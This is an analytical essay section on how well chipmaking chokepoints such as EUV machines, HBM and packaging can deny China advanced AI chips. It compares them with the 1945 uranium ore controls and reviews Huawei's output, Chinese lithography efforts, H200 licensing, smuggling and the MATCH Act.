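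Advanced packaging capacity is currently short. Zeng reports that TSMC is aiming for 125,000 wafers a month with CoWoS, its main packaging method. Some customers are going elsewhere, and Digital Today's *TSMC dominance shows cracks boosting Samsung foundry opportunity* describes how the bottlenecks have given rivals a chance to win business. Packaging is difficult, but the connections are coarse compared with the circuits on the chip. ASML's first machine for advanced packaging uses light of 365 nanometres, a longer wavelength than any of its DUV lasers. Packaging is a much weaker chokepoint than EUV because new factories can relieve the shortage in a few years, and China is already a leader in conventional packaging.

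More firms compete in design than in any other stage of chip production. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* lists AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, as well as others under development at Google, AWS, Meta, OpenAI and Groq. A design team needs good engineers and specialised software, but no unique machine. Nvidia's strongest protection against competitors is probably its own software, which AI programmers have used for years and are slow to abandon. Chinese firms such as Huawei also design chips, but they still need a foundry that can make them.

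AI chips are also hard to control after they are sold. They need little service from their makers, so a chip smuggled into China keeps working. The makers of chipmaking machines have more control over their customers after a sale because the machines need continuing service.

### Uranium in 1945 by the same tests

The Trust tried to corner uranium ore, so ore is the case in which officials misjudged a chokepoint, though it is not the best nuclear counterpart of a chip.

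| Test | Uranium ore, 1945 | EUV machines, 2026 | HBM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | The Trust's group had 97% of output from working mines | One | Three |
| Substitutes | None for uranium, but poor ore could replace rich ore | DUV with multiple patterning, at a higher cost per chip | Ordinary memory, which is slower |
| Replication | A few years, mainly with labour and common chemicals | Over 30 years the first time; probably much less for a follower | Probably some years, starting from ordinary memory |
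| Service | None | Continuous | Almost none |

Going by suppliers alone, an analyst in 1945 could reasonably have thought uranium about as easy to withhold as HBM is now. The large differences are in replication and service. Eastern European mines increased their output sixteenfold between 1946 and 1949 using methods that miners already knew. Sixteen times as many engineers would not finish an EUV machine in a sixteenth of the time, because much of the work has to happen in order. For example, engineers have to build a light source before they can test it and correct its faults.

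### The cheapest maker and the only possible maker

People who expect the denial of chips to fail can fairly argue that these market shares show only who makes a product most cheaply now. A state that ignores cost may be able to make it anyway, much as the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb without the Congo's rich ore.

Some evidence from the chip industry suggests that the small number of suppliers is partly a matter of cost. ASML says it relies on single suppliers because the parts are so specialised that using several would often be "economically impractical", which leaves open whether another firm could make them. In many cases it follows a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that a second firm keeps the ability to make the part. Nikon also built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s before giving up on them. A commercial firm drops a project when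 the likely return is too small, but a government that wants the machine for strategic reasons can carry on.

A large state could afford the sums involved. From 2019 to 2025, ASML spent about €23 billion on research and development across all its products. China's state-led chip fund has invested more than €87.5 billion in the industry since 2014, according to MERICS. A state could also accept a machine that no commercial foundry would buy. Ten machines that each print 22 wafers an hour match the output of one that prints 220, if the patterns are as fine and the yield is as high.

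The number of suppliers should carry little weight on its own, and writers who rest the whole case on ASML's monopoly are making a mistake similar to Groves's. A better argument for a real chokepoint is how long ASML takes when money is not the main constraint. Chipmakers badly wanted its larger-aperture machines, and ASML still needed almost ten years. A government that disregards cost could pursue several designs at once and avoid the dead ends ASML has already found, which might shorten the work considerably. But it would still have to get a first machine running and then spend years in a factory finding out what was wrong with it.

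## How far China can make advanced chips without the denied machines

Chinese foundries can make advanced chips without EUV machines. They own many of ASML's DUV machines, and SMIC already uses them to make processors for phones and data centres. Chinese companies are also trying to build their own DUV and EUV machines, but these will probably add little before 2030, so until then China's output depends mostly on what its foundries can do with the machines they have.

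### Getting fine lines from coarse machines

A factory can get below the 36-nanometre limit of a single immersion DUV exposure by turning each printed line into two thinner ones. This form of multiple patterning takes five steps:

1. The machine prints parallel lines about 40 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, and the factory trims each line to about 20 nanometres.
2. The factory coats everything, including the sides of the lines, with an even film 20 nanometres thick.
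3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the tops of the lines and the floors of the gaps. Film remains only on the sides.
4. It dissolves the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the material underneath.

The half-pitch is now 20 nanometres. Repeating the cycle with thinner films halves it again, to about 10, which is finer than the 14 nanometres possible with one EUV exposure. This technique, called quadruple patterning, works in mass production. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, claims to have reached 11.95 nanometres with it, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. TechInsights has so far measured only CXMT's previous generation, at 14.8 nanometres.

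The method suits memory chips because they consist mostly of regular rows. Processors are less regular, and the five steps produce only long parallel lines. To make a circuit, the factory has to cut the lines to length, and each set of cuts needs another exposure, aligned with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres. If the cuts are too close together for one exposure, they need two or three. A layer that an EUV machine prints in one exposure can therefore take several DUV exposures, with coating, etching and cleaning in between, and these added steps cause the extra time and defects.

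SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips this way. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge that an older ASML model still on sale to China is fully capable of making such chips. They think it could probably make more advanced ones if its owner ignored low throughput and yield, or if somebody subsidised the extra cost.

SMIC has since gone somewhat further. In December 2025 TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, the processor in a new Huawei phone, and found that SMIC had made it with a process called N+3, the successor to its earlier 7-nanometre work. Bloomberg's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) quotes TechInsights as calling it China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date. The research organisation Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about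 half the 224 million of the TSMC process that Nvidia's newest chips use. SMIC's next process should add only about 20%. The phone itself performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android model, according to a SemiAnalysis assessment cited by Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

### Why an AI chip is harder than a phone chip

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concludes that N+3 is not a viable way to make AI chips for data centres, because the process is new, DUV has limits, and AI chips are so much larger than phone chips that the yield would be low.

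Size matters this much because defects land more or less at random on a wafer, and one in the wrong place can ruin a whole die, the single piece of silicon that holds a circuit. With D defects per square centimetre, a die of area A has A × D defects on average. The share of dies with no defects at all is then:

yield = exp(−A × D)

The defect densities in this table are illustrative, not measurements of SMIC's process.

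| Die | Area | Yield at 0.3 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 1.2 cm² | 70% | 89% |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | 4 cm² | 30% | 67% |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | 6.65 cm² | 14% | 51% |

If extra patterning steps raised the defect density from 0.1 to 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the yield of a phone processor would fall by about a fifth, while that of a die for Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip would fall by nearly three quarters. A foundry can therefore sustain a business making phone processors on a process that would waste most of the silicon used for large AI dies.

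Huawei seems to have reached the same conclusion. Its 910C, the leading Ascend chip of 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For the 950, which relies much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the dies to about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, and ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer of about 707 square centimetres would yield about 14 good dies of the larger size or 53 of the smaller. Those would make 7 or 26 two-die chips, respectively. Each of the smaller chips contains less silicon, but the wafer yields about twice as much usable silicon in total.

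Part of TechInsights' judgement is therefore out of date. According to Epoch AI, SMIC makes the Ascend 950's dies on N+3, so the process does produce data-centre chips, although not very large ones. TechInsights may still be right that the process makes no commercial sense. The formula also somewhat understates the share of usable dies, because a designer can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

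### Huawei's plan to stack circuits

In May 2026 Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, claimed at a conference that Huawei would start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without EUV, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. Fortune puts the present gap between the two companies' capabilities at about five years, so a three-year gap in 2031 would be progress.

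The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, stacks layers of circuits so that more transistors fit above each square millimetre. The transistors don't get any smaller, so "1.4-nanometre" is best read as a claim about performance or density. The drawbacks are that SMIC has to make every layer with the same laborious patterning, a flaw in one layer can spoil the stack, and more transistors in the same space produce more heat.

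Huawei kept its first promise, to put the technique into phone chips in 2026. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that production has begun. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia should be stacking layers from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. In 2028 Nvidia would have the equivalent of over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, and Huawei about 137 million. Stacking is a way past the density limit of DUV, but TSMC can stack too, and it starts from denser layers.

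### How many AI chips Huawei makes, and what limits the number

Huawei does not publish its output, but Epoch AI estimates that the company made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Its estimates for Nvidia are 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

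Even that figure includes a good deal of foreign material. Epoch AI divides the 2026 chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, probably not true HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 chips, or 16% of the total, combine a Chinese-made processor with Chinese HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the memory's low bandwidth, and from a photograph said to show the chip, that it is closer to the memory in phones. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing the user's input when a model runs, a stage where slow memory matters less.

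Memory supply, rather than processor yield, currently limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre and better chips by the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of it for dies as large as the 910C's, it could supply nearly four million two-die chips a year even at the low illustrative yield of 14%. SMIC also has to make phone chips, and such a low yield makes each working die expensive. But if the government were willing to pay, SMIC could make far more processors than Huawei has memory for.

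CXMT is China's main hope for producing more HBM. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, describes the company's plan to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months. Only about 20% to 30% of the chips meet the specification, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory, a shortage that has helped push up the prices of Chinese AI chips by 20% to 50%.

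In late November Tom's Hardware still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. XMC, a smaller firm in Wuhan, has been building an HBM line since February 2024 but has no confirmed output. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips depends on HBM from CXMT and XMC, so it may well turn out too high.

Huawei also designs its own HBM but doesn't disclose who makes it. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a design that Huawei will present in 2027, with twice as many data lines as HBM4, the current standard. Huawei bonds five whole wafers together instead of drilling connections through the stacked chips, which makes it hard to leave out bad chips before stacking. If 90% of the chips on each wafer worked, only 59% of five-layer stacks would (0.9⁵), even with perfect bonding.

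CXMT has money to spend on the problem. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, Global Times reports, and it says it validated a more compact design for ordinary memory before its Korean rivals did. But its profits come from ordinary memory. While ordinary memory prices are this high, making HBM at a 25% yield is probably a poor use of a production line, so CXMT may need pressure from Beijing to convert many of its lines.

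Chinese HBM production should still grow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 99-fold, so Huawei would produce roughly 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. The forecast relies on company roadmaps. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than raw calculation for many tasks in running a model. If its 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

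### Chinese DUV machines

China's toolmakers have made the most progress outside lithography. In 2025, domestic firms supplied over 40% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought for etching and for depositing thin films, but only 18% of the lithography equipment, most of it for older chips and packaging. These figures come from the Chinese industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026).

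The lithography machines that China mass-produces are dry DUV models, which have no layer of water under the lens and print coarser patterns. SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002, says its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state newspaper Global Times. The claim is modest, although the newspaper is only repeating what the company says.

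SMIC needs immersion machines. In July 2026, news reports said that a Chinese company had begun producing them, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. ASML delivers about 130 in a typical year. A Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned firm set up in August 2023. Aishengna took in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. By the end of July 2026 it had delivered its first five machines for testing in chip factories, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

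The machine reportedly prints patterns for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with multiple patterning. Nobody has published how many wafers an hour it handles or how accurately it aligns them. ASML's best immersion machines handle 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometres. Alignment matters more than speed here because multiple patterning has to place cuts precisely on lines already on the wafer. A machine accurate enough for 28-nanometre chips could be too inaccurate for 7-nanometre ones. An earlier test machine from Yuliangsheng resembled an ASML model from 2008, according to the Financial Times.

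JPMorgan's analysts similarly wrote in July that having a handful of machines does not mean having machines fit for high-volume manufacturing. Supplier delays limit Aishengna to about five this year. Many of the critical parts still come from Japan, so the Chinese immersion machines remain exposed to Japanese export controls. A working one would still be a useful backup if ASML stopped servicing the machines China already owns.

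### The EUV prototype and the light sources

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had finished it early that year, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarises the report. Former ASML engineers, working under aliases, reverse-engineered ASML's machines and used parts from older ones, along with export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype generates EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

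The recruitment resembles the Soviet use of German specialists in uranium enrichment, except that these engineers came for money. From 2019 China offered semiconductor experts based abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Reuters' sources said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without these recruits. Huawei coordinates the programme, which involves thousands of engineers.

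Optics are the main obstacle. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML. Recruiting from ASML helps less here because the people who know how to polish the mirrors work for Zeiss.

Light sources are further along, and Chinese teams are trying several designs. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company claims 90% of the components are Chinese, but that mass production is three to five years away. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts by a different method. ASML's production sources reach roughly 600 watts according to Tom's Hardware, or about 250 according to IEEE.

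The power of the light source largely determines how fast a machine can expose wafers. If ASML's standard machine needs 250 watts to print 220 wafers an hour, the same machine with a 15-watt source would print about 13 (220 × 15 ÷ 250). If the standard machine needs 600 watts, the 15-watt version would print five or six. These figures are rough because a machine also spends time moving wafers, and they assume mirrors as good as Zeiss's. A state willing to run many slow machines side by side would still need the other parts first.

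Some Chinese designs avoid parts that China cannot buy. ASML's EUV light source needs a powerful carbon dioxide laser from Trumpf, but at least two Chinese teams are using solid-state lasers instead. The Russian report *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* describes one of them, EUVIC Optics, which has raised about $7 million. Its prototype can already be used to inspect chips and to develop the light-sensitive film, both of which need much less than a complete lithography machine. These uses are a sensible way for a small company to start earning money, and they give Chinese engineers practice with EUV light.

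Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that Korean experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that the publicity about China's progress is partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects have to show results and attract more money. South Korea competes with China in chips, which may bias these views slightly, but a prototype shown to the press is weak evidence of a machine that works in a factory.

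### How earlier forecasts turned out

Both sides have made predictions specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips in 2023 | No sign of mass production; Aishengna delivered five machines for testing in 2026 |
| Chinese media, March 2025: Huawei would begin EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026 | No report of a chip from a Chinese EUV machine |
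| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | About 1.5 million, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of them with foreign HBM |
| TechInsights, March 2026: N+3 not viable for data-centre AI chips | SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, with smaller dies |
| Huawei, May 2026: phone chips with LogicFolding in the autumn | Production has begun |

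Patel and colleagues' forecast was closer than the totals suggest. They expected CXMT to make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, and Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is 240,000. They did not expect Huawei to build half its chips around slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for the leading models. They may also have been right about the slower memory, in which case the 1.5 million chips are less useful than their number suggests.

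Huawei's plans were also a poor guide to which chips it would make. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a 2025 report that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 430,000, plus more than a million newer chips.

In this small sample, enthusiasts have expected Chinese-made machines too soon, and sceptics have underestimated how much Huawei and SMIC could do by redesigning chips around whatever was missing. A designer can make a die smaller or swap its memory within a year or two, but a new lithography machine needs parts that nobody in China has made before.

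This makes the official target of 2028 for EUV chips look too early. A UBS analyst compared China's lithography to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing 14 years later, so the same pace would put China's in 2040. China should move faster, since it knows which method works and has hired people who have done it before. If the prototype prints its first working chips between 2028 and 2030, and China then needs the five years ASML took to get from its 2013 machines to volume production, it would reach volume production between 2033 and 2035. This estimate could easily be wrong by several years in either direction, and the lack of good mirrors is a reason to expect a later date.

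### Whether the controls created China's toolmakers

Critics of export controls often argue that the controls have given Chinese toolmakers a market they could never have won on merit. Supporters reply that Beijing was going to replace foreign suppliers anyway, so the controls do no harm in this respect.

The supporters are right about Beijing's intentions. In 2015, four years before the restrictions on Huawei and seven before the controls on the whole country, China published its Made in China 2025 plan, which aimed to make it a leader in semiconductors and other advanced industries. It had already set up its state chip fund by then.

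These intentions brought Chinese toolmakers few customers, however. By 2022 SMEE had been in business for 20 years and had no immersion machine to sell. Chinese foundries usually bought from ASML when they could, and they still buy the DUV machines they are allowed to have. China accounted for about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. After the October 2022 controls, domestic firms' share of Chinese spending on chip equipment rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and Aishengna in 2023.

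The timing doesn't prove that the controls were responsible. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required foundries to buy at least half the equipment for new production capacity from Chinese suppliers, and it could have made that rule without the controls. But the rule would have been much harder to impose, because foundries would have had to give up better foreign machines that they could freely buy. With the controls in place, buying Chinese equipment is also a precaution against further restrictions.

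Most likely, Beijing would have funded the industry even without the controls, but the controls brought it many of its customers. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted by Kwang and Lee, thinks the controls slowed China at the top end in the short term. He adds that Beijing can keep funding the industry without worrying about returns.

With guaranteed customers, Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools could develop competitive products within a few years, and American toolmakers have probably lost some of that business for good. Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy ASML's EUV machines are eager for a domestic alternative, but none is for sale yet. Controls on EUV therefore gain more time for each lost sale than controls on equipment that China can copy quickly, which hasten the competition they were meant to delay.

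## Whether suppliers and governments keep the denial in force

China would need many years to copy an EUV machine, but those years help the United States only while ASML and the Dutch government keep refusing to sell one. The same is true of every other controlled product. The suppliers and governments that hold a chokepoint can change their minds, because the sales are worth a lot or because they want something else from the customer's government.

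The holders of uranium had few such temptations in 1945. The American and British governments wanted the ore for their own weapons and bought it in secret, and the glass and pottery makers who also used uranium had little power to object. Groves did raise a commercial risk with Patterson that December, but it was minor. He wanted the Trust's findings kept from Americans as well as foreigners, because some citizens "might be tempted to profit by the information".

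### Sweden's answer in 1945

Sweden was a harder case because it was neutral. Groves thought only Russia "and possibly Sweden" had both the ore and the industry to challenge the Trust's countries in the near future.

On 27 July 1945, ten days before Hiroshima, the American minister in Stockholm brought the Swedish Foreign Office a joint request from the United States and Britain. According to the *Memorandum by the Minister in Sweden (Johnson)* (1945), the two governments wanted Sweden to put its uranium under strict control and promise not to export any without their consent. The Swedish officials readily agreed to the control, since the government could withhold export licences. They were much less willing to tie Sweden to the two countries for years, and mentioned that Swedish scientists might find peaceful uses for the material. The foreign minister, Östen Undén, read the written proposals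 and remarked that they went "a long way".

Johnson replied that a purely Swedish system was not enough, because a later Swedish government could change it and allow exports. Undén suggested Johnson was afraid Sweden might give in to pressure. Johnson denied this, but said knowing about the uranium might tempt somebody to apply extreme pressure. The two men "danced warily around the subject of Russia", in Johnson's words, and understood each other perfectly.

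Sweden did control its uranium, but it set the terms itself. The Swedish government's *Kungl. Maj:ts proposition nr 372* (October 1945) proposed to bar mine owners from exploiting uranium along with their main ore. In 1948 American diplomats were still relying on an oral commitment from 1945. The US State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the United States Embassy in Sweden* noted that Sweden had a strong economic interest in atomic power because it had no coal and little oil. The embassy saw no chance of the United States getting Swedish uranium unless Sweden gave up its neutrality.

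Sweden's answer was good enough for denial. Swedish ore does not appear among the known sources of the Soviet project's uranium. Sweden wanted to keep its uranium and stay out of the quarrel between the great powers, so it had reason to refuse Moscow regardless of any promise to Washington.

### The British claim to half the ore

The United States and Britain also disagreed about how to divide the uranium they had bought. During the war the Americans received all of it. Early in 1946 the British members of the Combined Policy Committee argued, in a paper published by the State Department, that this arrangement had covered only weapons for use "against the common enemy in the present war". The arrangement had also left Britain with no reserve for its own programme. They proposed giving half of everything received since Japan's surrender to the United States and half to Britain and Canada together,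 the same split the governments used to pay for the Trust. They also warned that uranium might run short as all three countries' programmes grew.

The allies compromised later that year. Their quarrel was serious, but it did not help the Soviet Union, because both sides wanted more uranium for themselves and neither wanted to sell any. By contrast, an ally unhappy with the chip controls usually wants to sell more to China.

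### What Washington let Nvidia sell

From October 2022, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls about once a year. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, this stopped after December 2024, and the debate in Washington shifted to which Nvidia chips China could buy. The first dispute was over the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2023 limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July.

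The H200 is a much better chip. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse a licence, and now they would consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

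- Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many chips as it shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sales could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- The United States charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country on their way to China.

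In 1944 the American government paid a 15% premium on its share of the Congo's uranium ore, whereas under the H200 rule it earned money each time a controlled chip went to China.

Washington granted generous licences to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each was allowed up to 100,000 H200 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If all ten had the full allowance, they could have bought a million between them. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so a million would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire expected output for 2026.

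Most of these chips never reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing introduced its own import licences. James reports that these required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 chips each. By November 2026 around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter. Their combined computing power is about two thirds that of Huawei's expected output for the year, and the H200s come with the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks.

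It is hard to imagine Stalin's government leaving two thirds of a year's uranium in a warehouse. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says Beijing restricts the chips because it wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. A Chinese company that can buy H200s has less reason to buy from Huawei, so keeping them out protects the domestic market that American controls had created. China may also lose less computing power than it seems to, since Chinese companies could use chips that stayed abroad.

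On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of the same generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. In early December the American rule still allowed the sales, so they could resume if Nvidia and Beijing both wanted that. Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell China its next generation, called Blackwell. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would forbid such sales for at least 18 months.

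### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is about a sixth of the number of AI chips Huawei made the following year, although most of the smuggled chips were probably better. Prosecutors have documented fewer chips. In a case announced in December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which would be about 5,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

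Nvidia used to deny that anyone was diverting its chips to China. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) compares those denials with what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026. He testified behind closed doors on 1 December, and Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were being diverted, though not specifically Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). At a public Senate hearing two days later, Huang accepted that smugglers were getting computers with restricted Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to anyone who would divert them, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

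Enforcement also depends on officials who disagree with each other. US officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from Nvidia and rents out computing power, over possible diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies wanted to blacklist the company but the Commerce Department had not done so.

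Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on American chips in a data centre outside China and get much of their benefit without smuggling any. The Commerce Department had advised that the controls did not cover this, because the data centre sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule that reversed this position. The department said it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm takes this statement as a sign of a split inside the government.

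The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, which is low for a company that trains large models. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if a data centre later starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effect will not be clear before February 2027.

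The rented computing power may be worth far more to Nvidia than its direct sales to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is roughly five to six times the annual rate of its recent licensed sales in China ($2.4 billion × 4 = $9.6 billion). The forecast probably includes some sales lost for other reasons, since the rules also require licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because Nvidia has a backlog of other customers. If she is right, denial costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, but would cost it much more in a glut.

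### ASML, the Netherlands and the MATCH Act

ASML lost the Chinese market for its EUV machines before delivering any there. The American government could not block the sale in 2019 because the machine contained too few American parts for American export rules to apply. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, says American officials instead showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government then let ASML's export licence lapse.

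DUV machines, by contrast, were already selling to China in large numbers before the Dutch restricted the best ones in 2023, and China then bought more of those still allowed. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Each new round of controls seems to have prompted Chinese chipmakers to buy before the next one.

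ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. That is still a lot of business, and many members of Congress want to end much of it.

The MATCH Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also restrict spare parts and servicing for machines already owned by five named Chinese firms, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, with a possible 90-day extension. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines. ChinaTalk points out that American toolmakers are already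 barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to.

Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government is trying to stop the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, accepts the need for controls but says allies should coordinate them rather than have them imposed, according to TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that the White House has told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it.

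This is much the same argument that Johnson had with Undén. The Netherlands, like Sweden, controls exports under its own law and prefers to keep it that way, while Washington wants a commitment that a later government cannot easily undo. The main difference is that the Netherlands would be giving up a good part of the sales of its largest technology company, while Sweden had no wish to sell its uranium.

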